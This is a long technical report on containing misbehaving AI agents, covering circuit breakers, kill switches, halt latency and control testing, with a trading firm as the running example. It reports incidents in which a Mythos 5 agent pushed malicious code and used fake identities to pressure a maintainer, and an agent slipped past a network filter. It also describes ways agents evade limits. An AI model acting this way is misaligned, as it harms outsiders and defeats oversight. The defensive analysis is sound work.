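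The privilege gap is the number of levels by which the operation exceeds the agent's own level, with a minimum of 1. The breaker opens at a score of 10. A trading agent that normally places 10 orders an hour at its own level would have to place 100 to open the breaker, but the rate limit stops it at 60. The privilege gap is more useful because it raises the score of an agent that keeps trying operations above its level.

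Some settings can also prevent a breaker from ever opening. One example in Microsoft's tutorial uses a 60-second window, a normal rate of 10 calls a second, and a maximum of 1,000 stored calls per agent. If the code follows the tutorial's formula, the measured rate can't exceed 1,000/60, or about 17 calls a second. The score then can't exceed about 1.7 for calls at the agent's own level, or 5 for the largest possible gap of three levels, both well below the score of 10 needed to open the breaker.

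Breakers, like counters, need trustworthy labels. Microsoft's toolkit keeps a separate breaker for each combination of agent and session, and the tutorial's sample web service reads both names from headers that the caller sends, so a blocked agent could continue by sending a new session name. The firm should assign breakers by the agent's verified identity instead.

### Restarting a service whose database is broken

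In Podala Narasimha's example of the agent that keeps restarting a service, a limit on changes to each object and a circuit breaker stop the agent after a bounded number of attempts. The gateway's rate limit slows the agent down, and a separate monitor of the API server's logs flags the burst of restarts.

The study gives no numbers, but suppose the breaker opens after two restarts in a row fail to reduce the error rate within five minutes.

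| Time | What happens | Error rate | Breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent restarts the service | 20% | Closed |
| 10:05 | The gateway checks the error rate and records a failed repair | 22% | Closed |
| 10:06 | The agent restarts the service again | 22% | Closed |
| 10:11 | The gateway records another failed repair | 35% | Opens |
| 10:12 | The gateway refuses the next restart and alerts an engineer | 35% | Open |

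The API server accepted both restarts, so a breaker that counted only failed requests would have stayed closed. The gateway has to get the error rate directly from the monitoring system, because a confused or hijacked agent might wrongly report that a restart had worked. It should also refuse further restarts during each five-minute check. Otherwise the agent could restart the service several more times before the first check was complete.

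The breaker stops the attempts, whereas a rate limit spaces them out. It also helps the engineer diagnose the problem, since two failed restarts suggest that the cause lies elsewhere.

After the breaker opens, the agent may restart a neighbouring service, whose count of failed repairs is still zero. The gateway should therefore also count them across the whole incident.

Podala Narasimha's rules let agents restart services without approval only in development and staging. In production, an engineer has to approve each restart, so this loop couldn't run unattended. The breaker would mainly protect against an engineer there who approves one reasonable-looking request after another. Listing the earlier failed attempts in each approval request would also help.

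### Loops that no developer capped

Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 unbounded loops in their July 2026 scan of 6,549 agent projects, which give some idea of what a breaker has to catch. The two largest groups were 17 loops that retried after an error and 16 that kept handling tool requests. In 26 of the 68, the model's output determined when the loop would end.

Some of these loops would never reach a gateway that handles only tool calls. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't parse the reply or rejects the plan. When an assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty reply, it adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Both loops can repeat without limit and without calling a tool. To stop them, the breaker has to cover model calls too, for example by opening when an agent has spent a certain amount without completing any action.

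A cap in the agent's code can also cover the wrong loop. Hou and colleagues give the example of a nested agent with a limit on its own turns, inside an outer loop that keeps restarting it. Each run stays within the limit, but nothing limits the number of runs. A breaker at the gateway avoids this because it counts calls regardless of which loop produced them.

The scan was fairly precise. The analyser found 340 candidates, a language model reduced these to 74, and the researchers rejected 6 of those by hand. But the scan can miss an agent that repeatedly restarts a service, because each restart is a new decision by the model and the loop may not be visible in the code. The scan therefore offers little evidence of how often firms would need the no-improvement trigger.

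### A supervising agent

Fixed triggers catch only the patterns that somebody anticipated. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a governance platform for Kubernetes in which agents supervise other agents. Each high-risk agent has a "shadow" agent, which runs in a separate container with a different model and re-evaluates the first agent's planned actions. If the shadow agent detects that the first agent has drifted from its task, it raises a critical alert, and a governing agent adds an Istio rule that cuts off all of the first agent's outgoing traffic. For less serious problems, the governing agent can choose a milder response, such as notifying the owner.

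A supervisor like this could flag a single bad action. If the trading agent tried to buy shares in a company the client had asked the firm to avoid, the supervisor might flag the first order. A count of failures or refusals wouldn't help until the problem had repeated.

The main weakness is that a supervising model can make mistakes too. Anthropic's new monitors had the evidence of the Mythos 5 incident and still misjudged it. A planted instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead the supervisor, although using a different model for the supervisor should make this less likely. An attacker could also try to trick the supervisor into shutting down healthy agents.

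Even a low rate of false alarms could be a nuisance. At the fleet limit of 150 orders an hour, the firm's agents could place 975 orders in a trading session. If the supervisor wrongly flagged one order in a thousand, it would stop a healthy agent about once a day.

Huang and colleagues call the network cut-off a "millisecond kill-switch", but they report no measurements of its speed or of how often the supervisor is wrong. The cut-off happens only after a model has evaluated the plan, which usually takes much longer than a millisecond. Agents in this design put their requests in a queue, and the gateway collects them from there. Cutting off an agent's traffic doesn't empty the queue, so the gateway also has to discard that agent's waiting requests.

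The firm can get most of the benefit by keeping the fixed triggers and letting a supervising agent open the breaker but not close it. If the supervisor misses a problem, the fixed triggers still work. If it raises a false alarm, the firm loses some trades until a person closes the breaker.

### Stopping one account or the whole agent

Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a total one. He imagines a database that splits customers into three parts by the first letter of their names. A convention for people called Aaron overloads the part for A to H, while the other two keep working. A breaker that stays closed does nothing useful, and one that opens also cuts off customers such as Jane and Tracy, whose data is still available.

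To choose correctly, the breaker would have to predict whether a request with these particular details was likely to succeed. According to Brooker, callers usually don't have enough information about a service's internal structure to do that, and mostly shouldn't have it.

The trading firm could have the same problem if the broker froze one of its three accounts. The broker would reject every order in that account, and a single breaker for all orders would stop trading in the other two as well. The usual solution is a separate breaker for each tool or account, so that only orders in the frozen account stop. This works because the firm knows which account each order is for. It would work less well if the broker lost its connection to one exchange, unless the error message identified the exchange.

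Narrow breakers have the same drawback as narrow counter keys. If each account's breaker opens after three failures, an agent could fail six times across three accounts, twice on each, without opening any breaker. The firm can add a breaker that covers all of the agent's orders and opens after, say, five failures.

Brooker's objection is weaker when the agent is at fault. If a hijacked agent tries to move money out of one account, the firm has no reason to trust it with the other two, so the firm wants a total stop. The scope of the breaker should depend on the likely cause. If the broker rejects orders in one account, the breaker should stop orders in that account, but repeated policy refusals should stop the agent everywhere.

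### Who may close the breaker

A service's breaker can usually close by itself, because the trial request carries little risk and its result shows whether the service has recovered. A trading agent's trial would be a real order worth up to $2,000. The broker would probably fill it even if the agent were still making bad decisions, so a filled order would show only that the broker is working.

If the breaker treated a filled order as a success, it would close and let the agent continue. If it stayed half-open and let one order through every 15 seconds, the agent could place 240 orders an hour unless a rate limit stopped it.

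A person should therefore decide when the agent may place orders again. Microsoft's breaker stays open until an operator resets it, unlike the temporary block in Fernandez's protocol. Similarly, a monitor can pause a session of OpenAI's long-running agents, and the user can resume it after checking for a false alarm. At the trading firm, the person who decides should not be the trader waiting for the orders. Neither the agent nor its supervisor should have permission to close the breaker.

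The operator should find the cause before resetting the breaker. In Microsoft's toolkit, a reset also clears the record of recent calls, so if the fault remains, the agent can do as much damage as before until the breaker opens again.

The firm can still use a half-open state if the trials are safe. The agent could begin with reads, then place orders in the broker's test system. An agent that manages servers could use a dry run, in which Kubernetes checks a change without applying it. After these trials, a person could approve each real order for a while. Podala Narasimha ties every approval to the exact tool and arguments and makes it expire, so an agent can't use the approval for one order to place another.

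### Why deleting the pod isn't enough

If an agent is clearly out of control, an operator may try to stop it by deleting its pod. This can fail in several ways:

- A controller may start a replacement, which can carry on with the same task.
- Kubernetes gives the old pod time to shut down, 30 seconds by default. The agent's program may send more orders during this time, for example by finishing its queue.
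- The agent's access tokens may still work after the pod has gone. The Kubernetes API server soon rejects a token tied to a deleted pod, but another service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires, often up to an hour later. Anyone who copied the token can use it.
- Requests that have already left the pod continue to the gateway or the broker.

Forcing an immediate deletion doesn't reliably avoid the delay. Kubernetes removes its record of the pod without waiting for confirmation that the program has stopped, so the program may keep running on a machine that the control plane can't reach.

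On a platform such as kagent, where several agents can take turns in one pod, deleting the pod may interrupt the wrong agent. The platform can then load the faulty agent into another pod when its next message arrives.

### The order in which to stop an agent

Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed kill switch that revokes the agent's identity, ends its gateway sessions, isolates it from the network, and scales it to zero pods. The trading firm can run these steps from fastest to slowest at stopping new orders.

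| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the agent's calls at the gateway | New orders by the normal route | Orders already sent, and any route around the gateway |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | New access to services that check whether the credentials are still valid | Open connections, and services that check only the expiry time |
| Cut the agent's network access | Other routes, including ones that use a stolen key | Orders already with the broker |
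| Remove the pod | The agent's program | Open orders and half-finished work |

The operator should stop the agent at the gateway first, because one change there can affect the agent's next order. The operator marks the agent as stopped in the database that holds the action ledger. Each gateway replica should check this mark in the same database step that records an order as in flight. Once the mark is in place, no new order can leave, and the ledger lists every order that may already have left by the normal route. The operator should also mark the originating task as stopped, so that the agent's helpers can't continue it and the scheduler can't give it to another agent.

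Kubernetes can't directly cancel an individual token, but the operator can delete the agent's ServiceAccount, after which the API server rejects that account's tokens. Revoking a certificate or token may not end an open connection, so the gateway also has to close the agent's connections. The tool server holds the broker's key, which the firm needs to cancel the agent's open orders, so the firm should revoke that key only if someone has stolen it.

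Podala Narasimha argues that the gateway and credential steps are enough to stop an agent even if its pod keeps running. This is true if the agent has no other route, so the network step is a backup in case it does. But a quarantine rule can easily fail. Standard Kubernetes network policies only add permissions, so a new policy that allows nothing has no effect while an older policy still allows the connection. The operator has to remove the older policy or use a network layer such as Cilium, which has rules that override it. Some network layers also leave existing connections open when a policy changes.

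Another common method is to change the pod's labels so that a quarantine policy applies to it. If the controller uses the changed labels to count its pods, it will no longer count this one and will start a replacement. The firm should use a separate label for quarantine.

The operator should remove the pod last, partly because its memory and temporary files may help explain what went wrong. To do so, the operator should set the desired number of pods to zero, or suspend the Job if the agent runs as one. If a tool makes the cluster match a stored configuration, the operator must change that configuration too, or the tool may start the agent again.

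### How quickly a halt takes effect

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Control Room* that its system for stopping research jobs halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job sends an identifier with every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with the Control Room system whether that job may continue. The delay comes from caching these answers to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero.

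If a firm's gateway replicas cached the stopped mark, there would be a similar delay. In 35 seconds, a trading agent with a full token bucket could place five orders worth up to $10,000. The agent places so few orders that the firm can check the database before each one.

OpenAI put the check where the model runs because researchers write the jobs' code and change it often, while all jobs share a few ways of calling a model. An agent's breaker goes in a gateway for the same reason, but the two controls stop different things. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's process may keep running without model output. A trading agent cut off from its model couldn't decide on new orders, but its program could still send orders the model had already chosen. The firm should therefore block both model calls and tool calls.

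Control Room also refuses all requests if it fails, so the failure of one service halts all the research that depends on it. Brooker warns about this outcome, but OpenAI chose it deliberately. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many halts were false alarms.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes an incident from September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room. An agent in training got past a weak network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Amid confusion about whether to stop it, the run continued until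 someone intervened by hand two and a half hours later.

A faster halt mechanism would have saved little of that time. The trading firm should decide in advance who may stop an agent, and let that person stop it before the cause of the problem is clear. A mistaken halt would mean missing some trades, but an agent placing one order a minute could place about 150 orders in two and a half hours if no other limit stopped it.

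### Open orders and half-finished work

After the agent stops, its unfilled orders remain with the broker. An order to buy at up to $4 a share can still execute when the price falls to $4, even weeks later if it has no expiry date. The firm should get the list of open orders from the broker, because the ledger won't include any that bypassed the gateway. A cancellation may arrive after the broker has filled part of an order, so the firm has to check the holdings again afterwards. RTS 6 requires EU trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency.

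Cancelling every open order isn't always the safest choice, because some may limit a loss, such as an instruction to sell if a share price falls too far. If the firm cancels these, a person needs to decide whether to replace them.

Microsoft's kill switch handles unfinished work more automatically. The calling program supplies a list of the agent's unfinished steps and a reason for the kill, and the switch rolls back each step and stores a record. In the tutorial's example, a software agent was proposing a code change, running tests and deploying to a test environment, which are all fairly easy to undo. The example doesn't include revoking credentials, cutting the network or removing the pod, so the operator would have to add those steps.

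The firm can't roll back a completed purchase in the same way. If the agent bought 500 shares at $4.00 and the price has fallen to $3.80, selling them loses $100 plus fees. If the purchase was correct, selling the shares is also a mistake. The firm can automatically cancel unfilled orders, but a person should decide what to do with shares the agent has already bought.

If the halt interrupts a rebalancing after its sales but before its purchases, a person can use the ledger to finish the plan, reverse the sales, or wait. An agent that manages servers can also leave work unfinished. If it had closed a machine to new pods before a repair, the cluster would be short of capacity until someone noticed. Podala Narasimha's design reduces this risk by sending changes through a version-controlled repository where possible, so an engineer can see what the agent changed and restore the earlier version.

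## Testing that the controls work

Many of the faults described so far produce no visible error. A replica can allow one order too many, or a network policy can have no effect, while the gateway runs normally. The trading firm therefore has to cause these faults deliberately before the agent places real orders, and again after any change to the gateway, the network or the model.

### Seven tests for the trading firm

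The firm needs a copy of its set-up with four gateway replicas, the shared database and a test broker that records every order it receives. A script replaces the agent, because a model might not send the right order at the right moment. In each test, the firm sets the limits it isn't testing high enough not to interfere.

| Test | What the firm does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous calls at the limit | Brings the agent's count to 59 of 60, then sends 20 different orders at once through all four replicas | The broker receives exactly one |
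| Loss of the counter store | Deletes the database and its data after 40 orders | The gateway refuses all orders during the outage and allows at most 20 more in the same hour |
| Gateway restart in mid-burst | Kills one replica while it is handling ten orders | The broker executes no order twice, and every ledger entry ends with a known outcome |
| Timeout after the order executes | Makes the broker execute an order and drops its reply | The broker executes the order once, any retry has the original key, and the ledger shows the broker's result |
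| Double delivery | Delivers one request to the broker twice | The broker executes one order and returns the same result both times |
| Direct call | Tries to reach the broker from the agent's pod, using a valid test key | The connection fails, while the same attempt from the tool server's pod succeeds |
| Timed halt | Marks the agent as stopped while it is sending an order every second | No order leaves after the mark is in place, and the agent doesn't start again |

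The firm should judge each test by the broker's record, because agents in Li's experiments usually reported success even after duplicating an action. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how agents use software interfaces, also takes its results from the receiving service's stored state rather than the agent's final message.

A single passing run of the simultaneous test proves little, because a race between replicas depends on timing. If the fault appears in 2% of attempts, the chance that it never appears is 13% in 100 runs and about 0.2% in 300.

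The firm also has to confirm that each fault occurred. Xu originally ran 500 trials on each of two computers in which a reply was supposed to be lost or delayed after the action had taken effect. The logs didn't show whether this had happened, so Xu counted the results as unknown and ran a new set of trials with extra logging. For the timeout test, the log should show, in sequence, that the broker accepted the order, executed it and produced a reply, and that the reply was then lost. If the connection broke before the broker executed the order, the firm has tested a different fault.

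In the timed halt, the stopping procedure should take effect on the next order, but in a real incident someone first has to notice the problem. The loss calculation assumed that the gateway would stop passing orders 20 minutes after the first bad one. The firm can check this by starting a fake runaway agent without warning the person on call. If the rehearsal takes 35 minutes, the firm has to lower its limits or improve its alarms.

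### Pairing each forbidden order with a valid one

A gateway that refused every order would pass any test that sends only forbidden ones. Paired tests catch this fault by sending a valid order that must pass, then one that differs in a single detail and must be refused. That single difference also shows which rule is at fault when a test fails.

| Must pass | Must be refused |
|---|---|
| The 60th order in an hour | The 61st |
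| 500 shares at up to $4.00, worth $2,000 | 501 shares at the same price |
| An order that brings the total to the parent's 10,000 shares | An order for one share more |
| An order with a current task token | The same order after the token expires |

*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) used paired tests of this kind on a framework for trading agents. The agent can only propose an order, and a separate gate checks it against permissions the user has granted, which cover instruments, order size, exposure and daily activity. In the valid test of a pair, the order is within these permissions and a test broker receives it. In the other test, the user has revoked the permissions or halted trading, and the test broker must receive nothing.

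All 250 of these boundary cases passed in November 2026. Seventy-four concerned the authority to trade, and most of the others concerned research and reporting, such as whether a figure in a report came from the right calculation.

The perfect score shows that the rules worked in situations the developers had thought of, and they can rerun the suite to catch later changes that break a rule. The score doesn't show how often the gate would fail in use. If 250 cases drawn at random from real use had all passed, the failure rate would probably be below about 1.2%, but these cases came from the developers. The tests also ran with network access off, so they couldn't show whether an agent had another route to a broker.

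Yin's wallet was supposed to sign a transaction only if a setting called "confirm" was true. Some clients sent the word "false" as text, and Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the wallet accepted unconfirmed transactions. A paired test that used a proper true-or-false value would have passed despite the bug. The firm should send at least some test orders through the same client software as the agent, and ask someone who didn't write the gateway to add cases that its developers may have overlooked.

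A team should also check that its tests fail when a safeguard is missing. Yin switched off five safeguards one at a time, in small test programs that imitated the production code. Each safeguard had 20 test cases, which all passed while it was on. Switching it off reduced the number that passed to between 5 and 8 for three of the safeguards and to zero for the other two. The tests therefore detected each missing safeguard, although Yin notes that the same author wrote the safeguards and the tests, and that the programs did not use production traffic.

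The firm can also run the layer-by-layer test that Podala Narasimha proposes. It would switch off the gateway's check on parent orders and confirm that the database rule still rejects an order for too many shares.

### Recording refusals before enforcing them

The firm can first run a limit in record-only mode, also called shadow mode, to find out how many good orders it would refuse on a busy day, which scripted tests can't show. An operator can do something similar for changes to a Kubernetes cluster. Podala Narasimha's sample admission policy both denies and logs forbidden changes, but the operator could start with logging alone.

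In record-only mode, the gateway should add an order to the trial count only if the proposed limit would have allowed it. Otherwise, it can badly overstate refusals. Suppose an agent sends 80 orders an hour at a steady pace, and the proposed limit is 60 in any hour. If enforced, the limit would refuse a quarter of the orders. But if the gateway counts every order it sends in record-only mode, then after the first hour the count stays at 80 and the gateway marks every order as a refusal.

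The proposed limit of 60 orders an hour also gives no protection while it only records breaches, so the firm should keep a looser limit in force during the trial, for example 120 an hour.

Someone then has to review the recorded refusals. Suppose the gateway handled 3,000 orders and would have refused 40, of which the firm wanted 30 and a fault caused 10. The false-refusal rate is 30 out of 2,990 wanted orders, or 1%. But three quarters of the refusals were mistakes, and that share matters more to the person who has to handle them.

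The wallet's duplicate swap happened without an attacker, and blocking it would have been correct. The reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a refusal as a false alarm just because no attacker was involved. Yin does roughly this with the wallet's regular purchases, counting blocked runs as false alarms because they came from software the user had installed.

Published false-denial rates of zero also need checking, because they can rest on few test cases. Xu's full system wrongly blocked none of 1,000 valid actions, but these were repeats of only eight distinct requests. Fernandez tested 20 requests and reports no false denials at any of five threshold settings. However, a denial counted as false only if the default setting would have approved the request, which was true of just six. The strictest setting sent one of those six to a person and refused three others that the default would have sent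 to a person, but none of these four counted as false denials.

### Measuring the time to a block

The firm also needs to know how long a faulty agent can keep placing orders before a control stops it. To measure this, the firm runs a script that starts placing unwanted orders at a known time, then records when the last one reaches the test broker and how many got through. It should use the slowest of several runs in its loss calculation, because an average would understate the possible loss.

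If a circuit breaker has a fixed threshold, testers can calculate when it should open. Suppose a test script places $2,000 orders as fast as the token bucket allows, which is 5 immediately and then one per minute, and the breaker opens at $30,000 of orders in an hour. It should open after 15 orders, about ten minutes into the test. If 20 orders get through, the breaker may be using an old total, or some replicas may not be reporting their orders.

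Both measurements are necessary, because a count of actions alone, like the one from Fernandez's test with 500 transfers, can't be converted into minutes.

### The same safeguards with different models

Tests with a real model can show how the agent reacts to refusals, but they can mislead about how well the controls work. Yin tested the wallet's safeguards with 60 requests designed to cause known failures, such as choosing a wallet with no money in it. A run passed if the agent did what it should, which often meant declining the request or asking a question.

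| Model | Passed with safeguards | Passed without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7% | 10.2% | 71.5 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 86.7% | 10.0% | 76.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3 points |

The safeguards raised the pass rate by an average of about 74 points for the two models that were quick to act. The Gemini model was more cautious. Without any safeguards, it declined in 46 of the 60 cases to use a tool that could move money. A firm that tested only with that model might conclude that the safeguards did almost nothing. It might also not notice if they were disconnected, since the pass rate would barely change.

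A fourth model, GPT-5 nano, often ran out of time, so Yin had results for only about 20 requests with safeguards and could not draw a firm conclusion.

The large gains also need some caution. In the runs without safeguards, Yin recorded only whether the model asked to use a tool that could move money, without carrying out the request or giving the model a chance to reconsider. The scoring also counted a preview as a pass whenever the transaction shouldn't go ahead, and the safeguards include showing a preview.

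Removing either the balance check or the check that a transaction went through changed the pass rate by less than 4 points for each of the three models in the table, partly because the agent could look up balances itself. The 60 requests therefore can't show whether those two checks work. The trading firm should test the gateway with scripts that always attempt the forbidden order, then run the whole agent with at least one model that is quick to act.

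### A limit that never triggers

If a limit triggers no refusals for weeks, the agents may be behaving well, or the limit may no longer be enforced. Fernandez measures the boundary activation rate, which is the share of requests that the gateway refuses or sends to a person.

In one experiment, ACP approved six of 20 requests, a non-approval rate of 70%. Fernandez then put a filter in front of ACP that removed the information that made requests look risky. ACP approved all 20, the rate fell to zero, and nothing reported an error.

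Fernandez then replayed the requests with the risk restored, for example by changing the action to a transfer from a restricted account or by adding a history of refusals. ACP refused all 60 requests. The rules were therefore still working, and the fault was in the inputs they received.

Fernandez also built a monitor that raises an alert if the rate over the last 40 requests is below 10% or is falling quickly. When the filter gradually affected more of the traffic over five batches, the monitor raised an alert in the second batch because the rate was falling quickly. The rate didn't drop below 10% until the fifth batch.

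This would work poorly for the trading firm, because most of its orders should pass. If the gateway normally refuses one order in 100, a working limit would refuse nothing in about two thirds of 40-order periods, and the 10% alarm would sound almost constantly. The refusal rate can also fall because an attacker has learned to choose requests that score low, as Fernandez showed in another experiment.

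Test orders show more clearly whether the controls work, if the firm sends them by two routes. Fernandez's replayed requests went to ACP without passing through the filter, so they couldn't have shown that it had been removed.

| Over-limit order sent straight to the gateway's rules | Same order sent from the agent's pod | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Refused | The limit works, and the agents have stayed within it |
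| Refused | Allowed | The order bypasses the rules or loses information on the way |
| Allowed | Either | The rules are wrong or switched off |

ACP's server accepts replayed test requests over the network, but Fernandez notes that they can't include an invented history of earlier requests, so tests of history-based limits need direct access to ACP's code. The trading firm can instead send a real sequence of orders. It could create a test agent with a limit of two orders an hour, connect it to the broker's test system, and have it place three orders each morning, with an alarm if the gateway doesn't refuse the third. This checks that counting works, but not that the trading agent's own limit is still 60, so the firm should also test that limit with the 60th and 61st orders while the market is closed.

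### What model checking proves

Even a large set of tests covers only some of the possible sequences of requests, while model checking covers all of them, but only for a simplified description of the system. The designer writes down the possible states and steps, and a program checks whether any state the system can reach breaks a rule.

Fernandez did this for ACP with 11 safety rules, one of which is that ACP refuses every request from an agent in a cooldown. For one agent, the search covered about 3.1 million distinct states and found no violation. It also confirmed that an agent which keeps flooding the system is eventually refused. A larger search with two agents covered about 4.3 billion states and found no violation of the safety rules, but it stopped before finishing because the disk filled up after 10.5 hours. The remaining states could still contain a violation.

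The results apply to the simplified description, which leaves out some parts of ACP's risk score and never expires request counts. It also refuses any agent that reaches the flood threshold, whatever the agent requests, whereas ACP's published scoring rules only add points. Under those rules, reading public data starts at zero, repetition adds at most 35 points for an agent with no earlier refusals, and ACP approves any score below 40. Such an agent could therefore keep reading public data indefinitely without being refused, even though the model check found that flooding always ends in a refusal.

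The description also assumes that ACP checks and updates its counts in a single step, which rules out the race between two gateway replicas. The firm therefore still needs to send its 20 simultaneous orders to test for it.

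## Harms that stay within every limit

The gateway can pass all of these tests and still fail to prevent harm. A permitted action can be unwise, and a single one can be disastrous. Small losses can add up for months without reaching a threshold. Hundreds of agents can make the same mistake at once, each within its own limit.

### When one action is enough

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm, according to its *Incident Report*.

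AISI counted only 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 122 runs with seven models, and all 19 occurred in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about two per affected run, so a limit of five code submissions a day, for example, would not have blocked the harmful submission. A tight quota on all tool calls might have ended that run sooner, but it would also have cut off harmless runs.

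AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists the changes AISI made before resuming, none of which was a rate limit: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design.

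### Value caps, approval and reversible actions

A firm that has to let an agent take dangerous actions can limit the damage from each one in several ways.

| Method | What it does | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value cap | Limits the loss from one action | Large jobs need many small actions | The harm has no price or quantity to cap |
| Human approval | Lets a person stop the action beforehand | Every action waits for a reviewer | The reviewer stops reading |
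| Reversible action | Lets a person undo the action afterwards | Changes take effect later, or old copies need storage | Nobody notices in time |

A value cap, such as the trading firm's maximum of $2,000 per order, is the least disruptive option because nobody has to wait. An agent that manages servers could have a cap on how many pods it removes in one call, since, as Podala Narasimha points out, the harm in scaling a service to zero comes from the argument, not the choice of tool. But a cap on size treats malicious code the same as a useful change of the same length.

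Human approval works for any kind of action, but it takes a lot of time. If the firm's agents place 150 orders an hour and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, the firm needs five people who do nothing else. One person could review them all at ten seconds each, but would hardly read them. If one order in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, which makes it easy to stop looking. Podala Narasimha lists this approval fatigue among the risks that remain in the design, but does not measure it.

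The firm can reduce the number of approvals by having a person review whole rebalancing plans. Eight plans of up to 20 orders would cover the hour's 150 orders, and at five minutes per plan, one reviewer would need 40 minutes. The gateway would then use the parent totals to hold the agent to the approved plan.

Good review also depends on what the reviewer sees. Podala Narasimha's gateway shows who made the request, the reason for it, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The stated reason is the least trustworthy of these, because a hijacked agent can write a convincing one. In the AISI case, the agent tried to mislead the person reviewing its code.

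For changes to servers, Podala Narasimha suggests pairing every tool that makes a change directly with one that only proposes it for review. This keeps most changes easy to undo, but a repair at 3 a.m. may have to wait for an engineer.

A delay can make some other actions reversible. When an agent deletes a database, the system could disconnect it and wait seven days before erasing the data. Payments could be held until the evening before they leave the bank. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it can't bring back data that has leaked.

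A sensible rule is to cap whatever costs money and make other actions reversible where possible. Actions that can't be capped or reversed this way would need a person's approval, and there should be few enough of them for that person to read each request properly.

### Losses too small to trigger anything

Suppose the trading agent misreads prices and pays 0.5% too much for everything. It places 40 orders of $2,000 a day, which is within all of the firm's limits, and loses $10 on each. The broker fills every order, so the circuit breaker stays closed. The firm loses $400 a day, and over a year of 250 trading days it loses $100,000, which is as much as the daily value cap would let it lose in one day.

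Limits that reset every hour or day allow the same loss again in the next period. The firm therefore needs a running total of losses over weeks, which it can calculate from the broker's records.

Even this total takes time to distinguish from chance. Suppose the agent's daily result normally varies by about $1,000 (one standard deviation). After *n* days, the fault has cost 400*n* dollars, while chance alone typically moves the total by 1,000√*n* dollars. The loss reaches twice the chance variation after 25 days, when the firm is down by about $10,000. An agent without the fault that breaks even on average would lose that much in 25 days only about 2% of the time.

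A more specific measure works faster. The gap between the price paid and the market price at that moment should vary far less than the day's profit, so a steady 0.5% gap might be detectable within a day. But the firm has to think of this measure in advance.

An agent that knows the thresholds can stay below them, as Fernandez confirmed in an experiment.

Random checks avoid this problem because they have no threshold. Suppose one order in 20 is bad and a person examines five random orders a day. The chance of missing every bad order in a sample of *n* is 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 59 orders, or after 12 trading days. This assumes that the person recognises any bad order they examine.

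### Actions that are allowed but unwise

An agent notices that a payments service is slowly using more memory and restarts it at noon, the busiest hour. It has permission, and this is its first restart of the day. The restart fixes the memory problem but interrupts several hundred payments, so the agent should have waited until night.

The operator could add a rule against restarts at noon, but only after thinking of the problem. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but "cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise". The best available safeguard is to have a person or another model review the action before the agent takes it.

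AISI's later experiments suggest that asking the agent to reconsider is a weaker check. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, adding facts to the model's notes which showed that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four such facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with 16 facts, it continued the attack in every run. When the notes also told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

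Five of the other six models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

These models gave better answers than their actions suggested, so it may help to ask the question separately and have the gateway enforce the answer. Järviniemi and colleagues didn't test such a check. Its result would depend on what the model is told, since every model gave some invalid reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. The gateway should supply facts from its own records instead of passing on the agent's notes.

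### Two hundred agents with the same fault

Suppose the firm grows to 200 agents, each with a limit of 5 orders an hour, and raises its shared caps to match. A price feed then shows a stock at half its true price, and every agent decides to buy. The firm sends 200 × 5 = 1,000 buy orders, worth up to $2 million, and no agent exceeds its limit. An attacker with many identities could do the same, but here all the agents are genuine.

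The danger comes from agents failing together. Suppose a firm runs 200 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day and then sending 5 bad orders. The firm can expect 10 bad orders a day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, 50 or more bad orders in a day should happen less than once in 10,000 days. If all the agents fail together, the firm gets 1,000 bad orders on about one day in a hundred.

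Agents that share a model, a prompt or a data source are likely to fail together. Using a mix of models reduces this risk somewhat. In a separate simulated test by Järviniemi and colleagues, with 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the highest share among the eight models, while two models never did. But the other five did so at least occasionally, and a mix of models does not protect against a wrong price that all of them read.

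Separate runs can also influence each other. In the July incident, AISI started the agents as separate runs, but one left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

A fleet-wide cap limits the damage whatever the cause, but it also stops legitimate work. In the table's assumed busy hour, the agents have good reason to send 500 orders.

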